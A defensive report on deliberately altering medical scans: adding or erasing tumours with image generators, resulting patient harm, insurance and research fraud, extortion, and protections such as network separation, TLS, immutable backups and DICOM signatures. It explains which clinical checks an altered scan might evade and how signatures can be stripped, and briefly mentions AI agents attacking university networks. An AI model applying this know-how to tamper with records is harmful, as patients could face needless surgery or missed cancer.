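Follow-up after a nodule is found varies a great deal. For nodules over 8 millimetres, doctors can choose a repeat CT, a PET scan (which shows how active the tissue is), a biopsy or surgery. Zhou, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care*, followed 23,789 patients of a Californian health system whose CT scans between 2006 and 2016 had shown an unexpected nodule of 9 to 30 millimetres. About one in ten had lung cancer. The table shows the tests the patients had over the next 27 months, or until diagnosis for those with cancer.

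| Test | No lung cancer (21,433 patients) | Lung cancer (2,356 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Further CT or PET scan | 60.1% | 92.9% |
| Needle biopsy through the skin | 5.0% | 44.7% |
| Keyhole chest surgery | 1.0% | 30.4% |
| Any biopsy or other invasive test | 12.8% | 75.3% |

A person with a false nodule belongs in the first column, but the nodule may look like those in the second, so the chance of an invasive test is probably between 12.8% and 75.3%. More than a third of all patients had no follow-up imaging on record, so some victims would not be tested further.

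Repeat CT is the ordinary check most likely to correct the error, since a new scan would show normal lung unless the attacker altered that one too. But doctors could attribute the change to natural causes, because real nodules sometimes shrink or vanish. *Navigational Bronchoscopy versus Transthoracic Biopsy for Lung Nodules* (Lentz, Frederick-Dyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two kinds of biopsy at seven US centres. In 10 of the 113 patients assigned to needle biopsy, doctors called off the procedure because a scan that day showed that the nodule had shrunk substantially. A false nodule that disappeared would look like one of these cases, so the patient would avoid the needle, but the hospital would have no particular reason to suspect an attack. The patient might still face more scans, because one of those ten nodules later proved to be cancer.

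If the biopsy goes ahead, the risk depends on the method. For a needle biopsy through the chest wall, the doctor takes new CT images to guide the needle and would see no target. In navigational bronchoscopy, the doctor steers a thin tube through the airways using a map made from an earlier CT. *Efficacy and Safety of Cone-Beam CT Augmented Electromagnetic Navigation Guided Bronchoscopic Biopsies* reports a trial in which that CT could be up to three months old, and gives reasons for the delay including insurance approval, patients' availability and worries about extra radiation. A doctor using a map made from an altered CT could sample healthy lung.

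Ultrasound or 3D imaging during the bronchoscopy might show that the nodule is missing. A sample of normal tissue does not necessarily rule out a nodule. Lentz and colleagues classed samples of normal lung or airway as non-diagnostic, presumably because the instrument might have missed the nodule. Such samples came from 9 of the 121 bronchoscopy patients. This result can lead to another procedure instead of an all-clear. In both groups, 13% of patients had a further invasive test.

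In the trial, 32 of the 113 patients assigned to needle biopsy had a collapsed lung, and 13 of them needed a chest tube or a hospital stay. Of the 121 patients assigned to bronchoscopy, 4 had a collapsed lung, and 1 of them needed a chest tube or a hospital stay. The trial recorded no deaths in the year of follow-up.

The worst outcome for a healthy person is surgery without a biopsy first. In the study of referred patients, 55.3% had surgery as the first step, but this group had a very high rate of cancer. *Validation of robotic resection without preoperative diagnosis* reports that 17% of the nodules in such operations were benign, a rate similar to earlier reports. Surgeons therefore expect some of these operations to find no cancer. A pathologist who examined the removed tissue would find healthy lung, but the patient would already have lost part of a lung.

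Chingarande (2026) imagines such a case in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*. A radiologist reports a 12-millimetre nodule on a fake chest X-ray and recommends a CT, and the patient has a biopsy that finds nothing. Weeks later, security staff discover during a review that attackers had put 47 fake images into the hospital's PACS. The story leaves out the CT, which should have shown a clear lung unless the attackers had altered it too. It is realistic, though, that security staff rather than doctors uncover the attack.

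Adding a fake tumour to a scan can do harm even if nobody operates. Mirsky and colleagues point out that many attackers would only need to frighten the patient. A political candidate who expects months of follow-up scans to see whether a tumour is growing might withdraw from an election. A prompt repeat scan would limit this harm, provided that scan wasn't tampered with too.

### A cancer erased from a sick person

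Suppose a patient has early lung cancer and someone erases the nodule from the scan before the radiologist reads it. An earlier scan could expose the change only if it showed the nodule. Otherwise, nothing in the imaging record would contradict the clear result.

Removing a nodule from a scan may be harder to catch than adding one, mainly because a clear report usually ends the investigation. Doctors then have no reason to order a repeat CT or a biopsy, the checks most likely to expose an added nodule. Removal also leaves less to see, even for a radiologist who has been warned. When a scan shows a cancerous nodule, diagnosis usually follows fairly quickly, but erasing the nodule keeps that process from starting. Zhou and colleagues grouped 1,079 cancer patients by neighbourhood deprivation and found that the median wait for a diagnosis ranged from 34 to 45 days across the groups.

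If a patient was scanned because of symptoms, such as coughing up blood, a careful doctor may keep looking despite clear images. Someone who came for routine screening will probably be reassured by the result, and may therefore take later symptoms less seriously. For some other cancers, a blood test provides independent evidence. For example, erasing a prostate tumour from an MRI would not change the patient's level of PSA, a blood marker that can indicate prostate cancer when raised.

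The next scan would probably reveal the cancer, unless someone altered that one as well. In yearly screening, this could delay diagnosis by a year or more. The harm depends on how fast the cancer grows, but Lentz and colleagues note that early diagnosis offers the best chance of a cure. The radiologist might compare the new scan with the altered one, which shows a clear lung, and conclude that the cancer had grown quickly. The altered scan would then hide the original error. An image from elsewhere could expose it, such as a chest X-ray from another hospital or an abdominal CT that included the bottom of the lungs.

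Mirsky and colleagues list blood clots and aneurysms among the conditions an attacker could add or remove. In an emergency there may be no time for a second scan, so a patient whose clot was erased from the first could miss treatment needed within hours. But such a patient is often visibly ill, which gives doctors more reason to question a clear scan.

An attacker can add a nodule to almost anyone's scan, but can remove a cancer only from the scan of a patient who has one, and preferably before any doctor has reported it.

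### Fraud, research and extortion

A patient may alter their own scan to commit insurance fraud. Mirsky and colleagues describe someone who adds a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to support a disability claim. The fraud doesn't physically injure anyone else, and the payout can be large. An insurer could ask for a new scan at a clinic it chose. This should expose a false fracture more reliably than a false haemorrhage, because a small bleed could have cleared up by then.

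A false injury could also support a lawsuit. In RSNA's press release on the 2026 deepfake X-ray study, lead author Mickael Tordjman warned of fraudulent litigation if a fabricated fracture could pass for a real one. An opposing expert might detect a false injury in a CT volume. A court can also ask the hospital for the original file, which makes a doctored personal copy risky to use as evidence.

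Researchers could also falsify a trial by altering scans. Cancer trials often judge a drug by whether tumours shrink on scans, so small alterations to their apparent size could make a drug look better or worse than it is. A second radiologist who measured the same files would get the same false sizes. Mirsky and colleagues list falsifying one's own research and sabotaging a competitor's as possible motives. Someone falsifying their own trial would already have the scans, so protecting the hospital's network would do little to stop them. Chingarande warns that one fabricated study or dataset could influence medical guidelines, which would spread the harm to patients whose own scans are authentic.

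False images can also contaminate the data that developers use to train diagnostic software. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic synthetic X-rays without clear labels pose this risk. Poor fakes can damage a model, as the pasted pancreatic tumours did, but realistic ones are not always harmful. The danger is greatest when the image and its label disagree, for instance when a scan is still labelled "cancer" after someone has erased the tumour.

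An attacker could also hold a whole archive to ransom. Mirsky and colleagues describe someone who alters a few scans and then demands payment to reveal which ones. A hospital with good backups can often recover from ordinary ransomware, but backups help less here because the hospital does not know when the changes began, and the backups may include them. It would have to treat every scan as doubtful until it was checked, and repeating CTs would cost money and expose patients to more radiation.

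The damage to trust could outlast the attack. Tordjman spoke of "widespread clinical chaos" if hackers undermined confidence in the medical record. In a fictional scenario by Chingarande, a radiologist comes to doubt every image she reads, which could lead her to dismiss real tumours.

### Known cases

A limited search of news reports, the wider web and PubMed, an index of medical research, found no confirmed case of someone altering a real patient's scan to change a diagnosis. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues published in October 2026, found that the evidence on diagnostic safety comes mainly from controlled tests and does not demonstrate harm to patients in routine care. Chingarande says that nobody knows how common such deception is.

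The clearest case of fraud with medical images did not need a generative model. In September 2024, a radiologist at Wuxi Hongqiao Hospital, a private hospital in eastern China, exposed suspicious records. According to China Daily, these contained radiological diagnoses but no images or bar codes for the tests. Global Times reported that some of the supposed patients had never had a CT scan. The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud* reported that several patients had almost identical CT images and that one machine had apparently performed two MRI scans in a minute.

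*Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud* (Wang, 2024) reports that, according to the official investigation, a doctor would invent a hospital stay that suited the patient's health, and an ultrasound technician would copy matching images from the hospital's database of real patients. The article does not mention AI. Investigators suspected the hospital of illegally using nearly 22.3 million yuan (about $3.2 million) of insurance money, and police detained 24 people. About half the money came from fabricated records worth 5,000 to 8,000 yuan each, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,200 false records.

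A false document is sometimes enough to commit insurance fraud. Arnold & Porter's *Chinese regulators enforcement against medical insurance fraud* (2025) describes a medical sales representative who falsified patients' genetic test reports so that they could claim reimbursement. A court sentenced the representative to nine months in prison.

Insurers worry about fraud committed with AI. In Insurance Business' *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, the US National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association warns that AI can falsify medical records and create synthetic patient identities. Nobody has a firm figure for losses even from ordinary healthcare fraud. The association puts them at up to $480 billion a year, while another anti-fraud group estimates about $105 billion.

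### Arguments about likelihood

People who consider tampering likely can point first to the opportunities for it. Thousands of imaging servers accept connections from strangers, and many hospitals have weak protection inside their networks. Image generators have also become easy to obtain, and general-purpose models can now turn a normal X-ray into a diseased one from written instructions, although Wang and colleagues did not try this on CT volumes.

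Hacking also takes less skill now, as the AI agents' campaign against university networks in September 2026 showed. If AI can both break into a network and produce the altered image, people with a motive but no technical training become a more realistic threat.

The lack of confirmed cases is also less reassuring than it seems, because doctors would probably find an innocent explanation for a nodule that vanished or a cancer that seemed to grow quickly. Chingarande argues that hospitals should prepare anyway, because a plausible way for serious harm to occur is enough to justify precaution. This is a good argument for some preparation, but it doesn't establish how much a hospital should spend, since it applies equally to many other rare disasters.

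The opposing argument is mainly about motive. Ransomware probably pays better for most criminals, because it stops a hospital's work at once and pressures it to pay. Secretly altering a diagnosis earns nothing unless the attacker has a client, a claim or some other way to profit. US healthcare suffered hundreds of ransomware attacks in 2025, with no confirmed case of diagnostic tampering, which suggests that criminals prefer ransomware. This reasoning applies much less to a government, a terrorist or someone seeking revenge, who may not care about money.

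Most people who want to deceive also have simpler methods available. The staff in Wuxi copied real images or left them out, and the sales representative changed a test report. Someone trying to harm a patient might edit the radiologist's report or switch two patients' scans. Simple fraud can be detected, however, because insurers can search for duplicate images and opposing experts can ask to see the scan behind a report. If such checks became common, fraudsters would have more reason to use a generator, which can make every image different.

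Targeted harm is the hardest kind to carry out. The attacker needs access before the radiologist reads the target's scan, and may need to keep it for months to alter follow-up scans too. Even then, a biopsy, a symptom or an image from another hospital could make the attack fail. An insider has the best chance of succeeding, but would also be among the first people investigators question.

On balance, fraud by people who submit their own altered scans is the most likely use, because they don't have to break into a system and can choose when to act. Extortion and attacks on strangers are less likely, and a sustained attack on one chosen patient is probably rare. Hospitals can justify tighter access controls by the threat of ransomware alone. Spending specifically to protect against altered images is harder to justify from past cases. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much weight a hospital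 gives to a serious harm that its doctors would probably mistake for ordinary illness.

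## Securing stored and transmitted scans

Two sets of guidance deal specifically with the security of medical imaging. The American College of Radiology (ACR) published guidelines in 2025 together with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The guidelines are meant to replace advice from 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. Keen reports practical advice that four people who helped write the guidelines gave at a 2026 conference. The 2020 NIST guide by Cawthra and colleagues is more detailed, because the team built a model imaging network in a laboratory and tested the protections on it. The team used simulated scanners and did not stage a realistic attack, so the tests show that the protections work together but not how well they would withstand a skilled intruder.

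A hospital can work down this list in order:

| Measure | Alteration it blocks | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every device | None directly, but it reveals routes the other measures would miss | Staff time, repeated as equipment changes | A network search finds an unlisted device |
| Take servers off the public internet | Changes by strangers who connect directly | A secure connection for remote staff | A check from outside gets a reply |
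| Authenticate people and devices | Changes made with only a stolen password, and false scans from unknown machines | Extra login steps, certificates to renew | The PACS accepts a test scan from an unregistered computer |
| Encrypt connections | Changes to scans crossing the network | Setup, testing, sometimes new equipment | Captured test traffic is readable |
| Separate the imaging network | Changes from an infected office or guest computer | Network equipment, firewall rules to maintain | An office computer can connect to a scanner |
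| Patch software | Changes that rely on a known flaw | Downtime, waiting for the manufacturer's approval | The inventory shows versions with published flaws |
| Log changes | None, but logs help staff find and trace a change | Storage, and time to review the logs | A deliberate test change leaves no entry |
| Keep copies nobody can overwrite | None, but the original survives | Extra storage | A test restoration fails or returns an altered file |

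The protected copies come last but should start early, because money spent later cannot bring back an original that has already gone.

### Devices, outside connections and logins

The inventory should include scanners, servers, viewers, web portals, research machines, cloud accounts and manufacturers' remote connections. For each one, the hospital needs to know who is responsible for it, which software version it runs, where it sends images and whether it can encrypt them. IT departments often track the servers while biomedical engineers track the scanners, so someone has to combine the two lists. In the NIST laboratory, a discovery tool found more than 20 devices on the imaging network. It identified some operating systems and open connections, but staff had to enter the rest by hand.

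A hospital can answer many of the questions about encryption from manufacturers' documents. DICOM's *Security* page recommends the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security (MDS2), a standard form. A product's DICOM conformance statement is also useful, because the template in DICOM (2026) has entries for the product's secure connection settings, their default values and whether the hospital can change them.

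The next step is to check from outside the hospital whether any imaging server or portal, on site or in the cloud, responds to requests from unknown computers. Radiologists who work from home can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the hospital's network, so the PACS itself does not have to be reachable directly from the internet.

Everyone who uses the PACS should have their own account and log in with a password and a second factor, such as a one-time code. This matters because most successful attacks exploit human behaviour, a point that Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* attributes to ACR/SIIM. A second factor makes a stolen password much less useful, but it does not help if malicious software is already running on a computer where a doctor has logged in.

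Limiting what each account can do reduces the damage in that case. Most doctors need to view scans but have no reason to replace or delete them. Cawthra and colleagues rate weak login controls and excessive permissions "very high" for both severity and prevalence. In their laboratory, a radiology account could open only radiology studies, and service engineers connected through a VPN and a monitored gateway that required two-factor authentication. A hospital should also change or remove access whenever someone changes jobs or leaves.

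Scanners and servers also need to prove their identity. Many PACS servers identify a scanner by its network address or its "AE title", a name the scanner sends when it connects. Neither is secret, so another machine can use them. Certificates are much stronger proof of identity.

### How TLS protects a DICOM transfer

TLS is the protocol that protects online banking, and DICOM has supported it since 1999. The details vary between versions, but sending a scan works roughly like this:

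1. The scanner's workstation contacts the PACS server, and the two agree on a TLS version and encryption methods.
2. The server presents a certificate, a file that links its name to a public key and carries the signature of an authority the hospital trusts. The workstation checks the signature, name and expiry date. The server then proves that it has the matching secret key.
3. If the hospital requires it, the workstation proves its own identity in the same way.
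4. The two machines establish new secret keys for the connection. Someone who only records the exchange cannot work them out.
5. The workstation splits the scan into pieces called records, encrypts each one and adds a tag calculated from its contents and a secret key. The server checks every tag.

A TLS record holds at most 16,384 bytes, so a 315-megabyte chest CT needs at least 19,200 of them. If someone on the network changes even one voxel, the authentication tag on the record containing it no longer matches. DICOM (2026) requires the machines to then drop the connection. The scanner can send the scan again, but if the failures repeat, staff should look for a fault or interference.

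The same rules ban "null" settings, which would turn off encryption or integrity checks. They require TLS 1.2, or preferably TLS 1.3 when both machines support it. A stricter set of rules in DICOM (2024) requires servers to support both versions and sets minimum key lengths for certificates, such as 2,048 bits for RSA, a common type of key. Both sets of rules bind only products that claim to follow them, so a hospital should require the set it wants in its purchase contracts.

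Encryption without certificates doesn't stop an attacker between the scanner and the PACS from setting up an encrypted connection with each and altering the scans as they pass through. Certificate checks prevent this if the software performs them. DICOM requires a server to support checks in both directions, but the hospital can switch off the check on the sender. The PACS would then encrypt every transfer but still accept false scans from any computer that could reach it.

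When a certificate expires, scans may stop arriving, and someone under pressure may turn off certificate checks to get the department working again. Assigning each certificate an owner and renewing it well before it expires is safer. An attacker who takes over a scanner's workstation can usually also use its certificate, so TLS cannot protect a scan from changes made before it leaves that machine.

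A VPN does not fully replace TLS. According to DICOM's security page, sites commonly send unencrypted DICOM to each other through a VPN, but this may be inadvisable. The VPN may encrypt the scan only between the two buildings, so an intruder inside either one could still read or alter it.

### Why traffic often stays unencrypted

After testing the hospital network in 2019, Mirsky and colleagues asked the hospital's PACS supplier about encryption. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, confirmed that its hospitals did not turn encryption on because "it is not common practice". Some old scanners cannot encrypt, and a PACS that accepts only encrypted scans will reject theirs, so hospitals leave the unencrypted connection open for every device.

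Newer evidence suggests that servers have improved more than scanners. The consultancy Innolitics, in the undated *Do You Need DICOM TLS?*, writes that the port reserved for encrypted DICOM is commonly used only at the PACS end. Huq and Alves found hardly any internet-facing servers using that port. Neither source gives the share of hospitals that encrypt their internal traffic, and internet-facing servers are probably worse protected than average. A buyer should assume that encryption is off until a test shows otherwise.

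### Checking that the image is encrypted

A connection set to use TLS can still carry readable data, as the 2019 test found. Cawthra and colleagues checked their network by sending a test study, recording the traffic and trying to read it with a network analysis program. A hospital's network team can do the same with a scan of a plastic test object under an invented patient name, so that the recording contains no real patient's data.

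If the connection is unencrypted, the analyst can usually find the invented name and standard DICOM fields in the recording. Their absence suggests that the image is encrypted but does not prove it, because the recording may have missed part of the transfer. The analyst should confirm that the recording covers the whole transfer and that the connection was set up to encrypt the data.

The hospital should test every connection that carries a scan. Cawthra and colleagues tested the links from the scanner to the PACS, from the PACS to a second archive, and from the archive's viewer to a web browser. In 2019 the hospital's scanner sent an extra copy to a web viewing service, and testing only the PACS connection would not have revealed it. Staff should also try to send the test scan without encryption. If the PACS accepts it, attackers may be able to use the unencrypted connection too.

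### What disk encryption can and cannot do

Disk encryption makes data unreadable without the key, so a thief who takes a switched-off server or a drive from a cupboard cannot view the scans on it unless the key was stored with them. The thief could damage the encrypted data but could not add a believable nodule to a scan.

Disk encryption does not stop an attacker who uses an authorised account while the server is running. The operating system has to decrypt scans whenever an authorised program opens them, or radiologists could not use them. Suppose an attacker logs in with a PACS administrator's account, opens a scan, adds a nodule and saves it. The system, working as designed, decrypts the original for the attacker and then encrypts the altered version.

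Cloud storage has the same weakness. The NIST laboratory's cloud provider encrypted stored data with strong 256-bit keys, but anyone with valid credentials for the storage account could still get the data through the normal service. Disk encryption slows modern computers very little and is worth using for portable devices and drives that will be discarded. But limiting which accounts can replace a stored scan gives a hospital more protection against tampering.

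### Separate networks and software updates

Separating the imaging network keeps an infected office computer from reaching the scanners. Cawthra and colleagues divided their network into 11 zones, including ones for scanners, viewers, databases, guests and manufacturers. A firewall between zones allowed only connections on an approved list. A computer on the guest network could open outside websites but not reach the PACS or the archive.

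Most of the work in maintaining network zones is keeping the rules current. When a new scanner cannot send images, staff will ask for a quick exception, and a few broad exceptions can undo the separation. Zones also do not stop an infected device from attacking another in the same zone, so the NIST team added restrictions that let the scanner communicate only with the PACS.

Discs need their own check, ideally on a separate import computer. The 128-byte preamble of a DICOM file can hide malware, so DICOM's security page advises hospitals to check imported files for viruses and prevent import computers from running programs stored on discs.

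The ACR/SIIM guidelines call for hospitals to install scanner updates immediately. Cawthra and colleagues assume that this will often be impossible, because a patch may not exist or the hospital may not be able to install it in time. A hospital should therefore install an approved patch promptly and, until one is available, restrict which machines can reach the vulnerable device. Benoît Desjardins, a radiologist and co-author of the guidelines, recommends that contracts require suppliers to list each product's components, give notice of breaches and provide access to their logs. The component list lets the hospital quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its equipment.

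### Logs and copies that survive an attack

A useful PACS log records who stored, replaced or deleted each image, from which computer and when. It should go promptly to a separate system where PACS administrators cannot edit it. Cawthra and colleagues warn that some "super user" accounts can access systems, data and logging features, which would let one person change a scan and erase the evidence. The machines' clocks also have to agree, or investigators may put events in the wrong order.

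File-monitoring software raises an alarm when someone changes a protected file. The NIST team used it for system software, not for images. It could also monitor completed scans, but legitimate corrections would trigger alarms, and it would not detect changes made before a scan reached the archive.

Network monitoring software may also stop raising alarms without anyone noticing. In the NIST laboratory, a program that had learned the network's normal traffic flagged the team's own search for devices on the network as suspicious. It flagged the second search too, but no later ones from the same device. These searches were harmless, but an attacker could search a network in the same way. Staff should repeat such tests to check which activity the software no longer flags.

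Ordinary backups are weak protection against an alteration that goes unnoticed. Suppose a hospital keeps nightly backups for 30 days and someone alters an old scan on 1 March. If a doctor becomes suspicious on 1 May, every remaining backup contains the altered scan. The hospital needs a copy made soon after the scan, on storage where nobody, including an administrator, can replace or delete it until a set date. It should save later corrections as new versions and keep the first one.

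An offline copy gives further protection. In an article on cybersecurity for radiologists, Hardner (2026) advises practices to ask about "air-gapped" backups, which have no network connection. The hospital also has to practise restoring scans. Cawthra and colleagues rate untested recovery a "very high" weakness. James Whitfill, who also co-wrote the guidelines, told Keen that forensic work after a major attack may take at least a week. Investigators work backwards through the copies to find one from before the attack, and staff then have to match the restored images with the right reports. Whitfill also recommends giving scanners extra storage so that they keep their own copies for longer.

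### What the law requires

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare organisations to protect electronic health information from improper alteration. However, encryption is "addressable", which means an organisation can decide against it if it documents why encryption would not be reasonable and uses a suitable alternative where there is one. A hospital with old scanners may therefore be able to legally leave some traffic unencrypted.

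In January 2025 the government proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule that would require encryption, multifactor authentication, separated networks and annual penetration tests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The 2026 regulatory agenda lists July 2027 for final action, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. The previous agenda listed May 2026. These dates are only planning estimates, and the existing rule still applies, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026).

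The proposal may change before then or never take effect. Paubox, an email security company, reports that more than 100 organisations asked the government in December 2025 to withdraw it, citing an official estimate of roughly $9 billion in first-year costs. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) criticises the proposal for calling for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A separate HIPAA rule from November 2026, described in Hughes's *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026), covers privacy and patients' access to records and does not replace the security proposal.

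The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires both small clinics and large hospitals to have security appropriate to the risk, including protection against unauthorised alteration, and lists encryption as one possible measure. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive adds duties on access control, backups, incident handling and, where appropriate, encryption, mainly for medium-sized and large healthcare providers. Member states apply NIS2 through national laws, so a hospital has to check its own country's version. The European Commission's January 2025 action plan on hospital cybersecurity creates no such duties by itself.

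### A small clinic with an old scanner

Suppose a clinic has one CT scanner that cannot encrypt, a PACS server, two viewing computers and a reception computer, all on one network. A radiologist reads scans from home through an internet connection that leads straight to the PACS. The clinic cannot afford a new scanner, but it can change how the machines connect:

| Connection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
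| Radiologist's home to PACS | Open to the internet | VPN with a second login factor, then TLS |
| Scanner to PACS | Unencrypted on the shared network | Encrypted between two gateways |
| Viewing computers to PACS | Unencrypted, with a shared password | TLS and individual accounts |
| Reception computer to PACS | Unrestricted | Blocked, with scheduling through the RIS |
| PACS to backup | Each copy replaces the last | New versions on storage nobody can overwrite |

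The clinic should close the public connection first, because this shuts out the most potential attackers and may require only a router change and a VPN.

The clinic should then ask the manufacturer whether an update would let the scanner encrypt the scans it sends. Some old equipment supports an early version of TLS, and DCMTK, an open-source DICOM toolkit, still documents settings for connecting to such equipment. Outdated TLS is better than none on an isolated connection, but the clinic should not rely on it across a shared network.

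If the scanner has no usable encryption, the clinic can put a small gateway next to it and another next to the PACS. Cawthra and colleagues used this arrangement with their simulated scanner. The scanner sends an ordinary DICOM transfer to the first gateway, which encrypts it. The second gateway checks and decrypts it, then passes it to the PACS. The gateways let the scanner communicate only with the PACS and, in this clinic, with the RIS that supplies its worklist. The connection to the RIS needs the same protection.

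The short cables between each gateway and its machine remain unencrypted, so both ends need to be in locked rooms or cabinets. If the scanner and PACS are in the same locked room, a dedicated cable between them may be a reasonable and cheaper alternative. Neither arrangement protects scans from someone who takes over the scanner's workstation, which is a particular risk with old machines. According to 24x7, AdvaMed, a trade association for device manufacturers, warns that outdated imaging equipment is more likely to have infections that nobody can resolve. The clinic should disable the workstation's unused USB ports and keep email and web browsing off it.

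Before relying on the gateways, the clinic should send a test scan, record the traffic between them and try to read it. It should also confirm that the reception computer cannot reach the scanner or the PACS. If a gateway breaks down, a radiologist can read urgent scans at the scanner while staff replace it. The clinic should write down that procedure in advance. Otherwise, someone is likely to reconnect the scanner to the shared network and leave it there.

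## Proving that a scan has not been changed

TLS protects a scan only while it crosses the network. A digital signature stays in the file, so a viewer can check the scan years later. Mirsky and colleagues considered a signature from the scanner the best way to detect an attack like CT-GAN.

### Signing a scan of four voxels

Signing starts with a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. The scanner signs the hash with a secret private key, and the viewer checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have.

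Suppose a scan has only four voxels, with the values 150, 160, 140 and 155. The hash is the remainder when (1 × 150) + (2 × 160) + (3 × 140) + (4 × 155) is divided by 33. The scanner's private key is 7 and its public key is 3.

1. The scanner calculates the hash. The sum is 150 + 320 + 420 + 620 = 1,510, which leaves a remainder of 25.
2. The scanner raises the hash to the power of its private key and divides by 33 again. 25⁷ leaves a remainder of 31, so the scanner stores 31 in the file as the signature.
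3. The viewer calculates the hash again from the voxels it received.
4. The viewer raises the signature to the power of the public key. 31³ is 29,791, which leaves a remainder of 25. If this matches the hash from step 3, the viewer accepts the scan.

Now suppose someone raises the third voxel by a single unit:

| Scan | Voxels | Hash from the voxels | Hash from the signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
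| Original | 150, 160, 140, 155 | 25 | 25 | Match |
| Altered | 150, 160, 141, 155 | 28 | 25 | No match |

To hide the change, the attacker would need a signature for 28, and making one takes the private key.

This toy version is easy to defeat. Raising the first voxel by 33 leaves the hash unchanged, and anyone can work out the private key from 3 and 33. Real signatures use far larger numbers. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, a 78-digit number. In RSA, the type of signature in the example, a 3,072-bit key replaces 33 with a number of about 925 digits.

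A CT volume usually has one file per slice, each with its own signature, so failed checks show which slices to examine. In a scan with slices 1 millimetre apart, a false nodule 14 millimetres wide would invalidate at least 14 signatures. A failed check does not show how much of a file was altered, so someone has to compare the slices with an unaltered copy to find the exact voxels that changed.

### What DICOM allows a scanner to sign

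DICOM has supported digital signatures since 2001. A signature can cover all or part of an image and is stored in the header with the signer's certificate, as Eichelberg and colleagues describe. The most useful kind against tampering is the Creator signature, which the scanner makes. DICOM calls it a "lifetime data integrity check", but does not require even products that support Creator signatures to add them.

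A Creator signature must cover the image, the identifiers of the image, series and study, and any details of the equipment. It need not cover the patient's name, so staff can correct a misspelt name without invalidating the signature, but someone could also put another patient's name on an authentic scan. It also need not cover the group of fields that holds the distance between voxels in an ordinary CT slice, which viewers use to measure nodules. Manufacturers may sign additional fields, so a hospital should ask which ones a scanner includes.

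A technician or doctor can add an Authorization signature to show that they approved the image. It covers the details they could check on the screen, which normally include the patient's name. Several people and machines can sign the same file.

No DICOM signature covers the whole file. According to a change proposal from DICOM (2025), the parts left out include the signatures themselves and fields whose type the software does not recognise. The preamble, where malware can hide, is also left out, so a valid signature does not replace a virus scan.

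Separate signatures on each slice also don't show that a slice is missing. To address this, DICOM allows a report to list the images it refers to, along with the hash or signature of each one, and the radiologist can then sign the report. If someone later removes or alters a slice, the archive no longer matches the signed list.

### Who should hold the keys

The private key for a Creator signature belongs in the scanner, preferably in a chip that can sign with the key but not reveal it. PACS administrators should not have a copy, since they can already replace stored images and could then sign the replacements. Each scanner should have its own key, so that a stolen key casts doubt only on that scanner's images.

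According to DICOM, service or installation engineers typically set up the scanner's certificate and private key, so a hospital should ask whether the manufacturer keeps copies of the key and who can access them. Under DICOM, the software gets the signer's certificate for an Authorization signature through a procedure the hospital chooses, such as a login or a smart card. A smart card is safer than a login if the key cannot leave the card, because malicious software that steals a password can use it from another computer.

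A public key needs a trusted certificate that ties it to a particular scanner or person. Without one, an attacker could make a new pair of keys, sign the altered scan and attach the new public key, and the signature would still verify. DICOM leaves each site to decide how to issue and distribute certificates, and in 2020 Eichelberg and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for renewing them automatically across a PACS.

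Certificates usually expire after a few years, but hospitals may need scans for much longer. Signing a large archive again before each expiry would be impractical, so a certified timestamp is usually better. An outside service adds the date and time to the signature and signs the result. This shows that the scanner's signature existed before its certificate expired. The timestamp's own signature also ages, so it may need a newer timestamp later.

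Certified timestamps also help if someone steals the signing key. The ordinary date in a DICOM signature comes from the machine that signed, so a thief with the key can enter any date. If the hospital has certified timestamps and knows when the theft happened, it can still trust signatures timestamped before then.

Another option is to publish the hash in a blockchain, a shared record that is practically impossible to rewrite. This dates the hash without relying on a single timestamping company. But neither method can show that a scan was authentic when someone submitted its hash.

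### The check has to happen

A signature protects a scan only if the viewer checks it. Mirsky and colleagues advise administrators to confirm that certificates are valid and that radiologists' viewers verify the signatures. DICOM's rules for products that handle signatures require them to check incoming images only "wherever possible", so a buyer needs to know what a particular viewer does. The simplest test is to change one voxel in a signed scan of a plastic test object and open the altered scan in the viewer, which should show a warning that the radiologist cannot miss.

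The hospital should repeat the test with the signature deleted. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that if a hospital uses both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can remove the signature and the altered scan will look like any other unsigned one. The hospital can guard against this by recording the date each scanner began signing and treating any later unsigned scan from that machine as suspect. These dates must be stored where an attacker cannot edit them.

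Signatures also leave some attacks untouched:

- **Alteration before signing:** If an attacker controls the scanner's workstation and changes the image before it is signed, the altered scan gets a valid signature.
- **A stolen key:** The thief can sign altered scans until the hospital discovers the theft and cancels the certificate, and afterwards too if a viewer does not check for cancelled certificates.
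- **Old archives:** A hospital can sign its existing scans now, but this only protects them from future changes. If someone altered a scan last year, the new signature covers the altered version.
- **An infected viewer:** Malicious software can change the image after the viewer has checked it, or show a false "valid" message.

Forensic detectors could still help with the first three.

### Legitimate changes that break a signature

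A viewer cannot tell from a failed signature check whether the cause was an attack or a routine change, such as compressing, anonymising or correcting the scan.

| Change | Effect on the scanner's signature | How to keep the scan verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless compression | Usually none if the scanner signed the uncompressed data | Have the scanner sign uncompressed data |
| Lossy compression | Breaks it, because voxel values change | Keep the signed original and sign the compressed copy separately |
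| Anonymisation | Breaks it if the software replaces identifiers that the signature covers | Check the original, then sign the anonymised copy |
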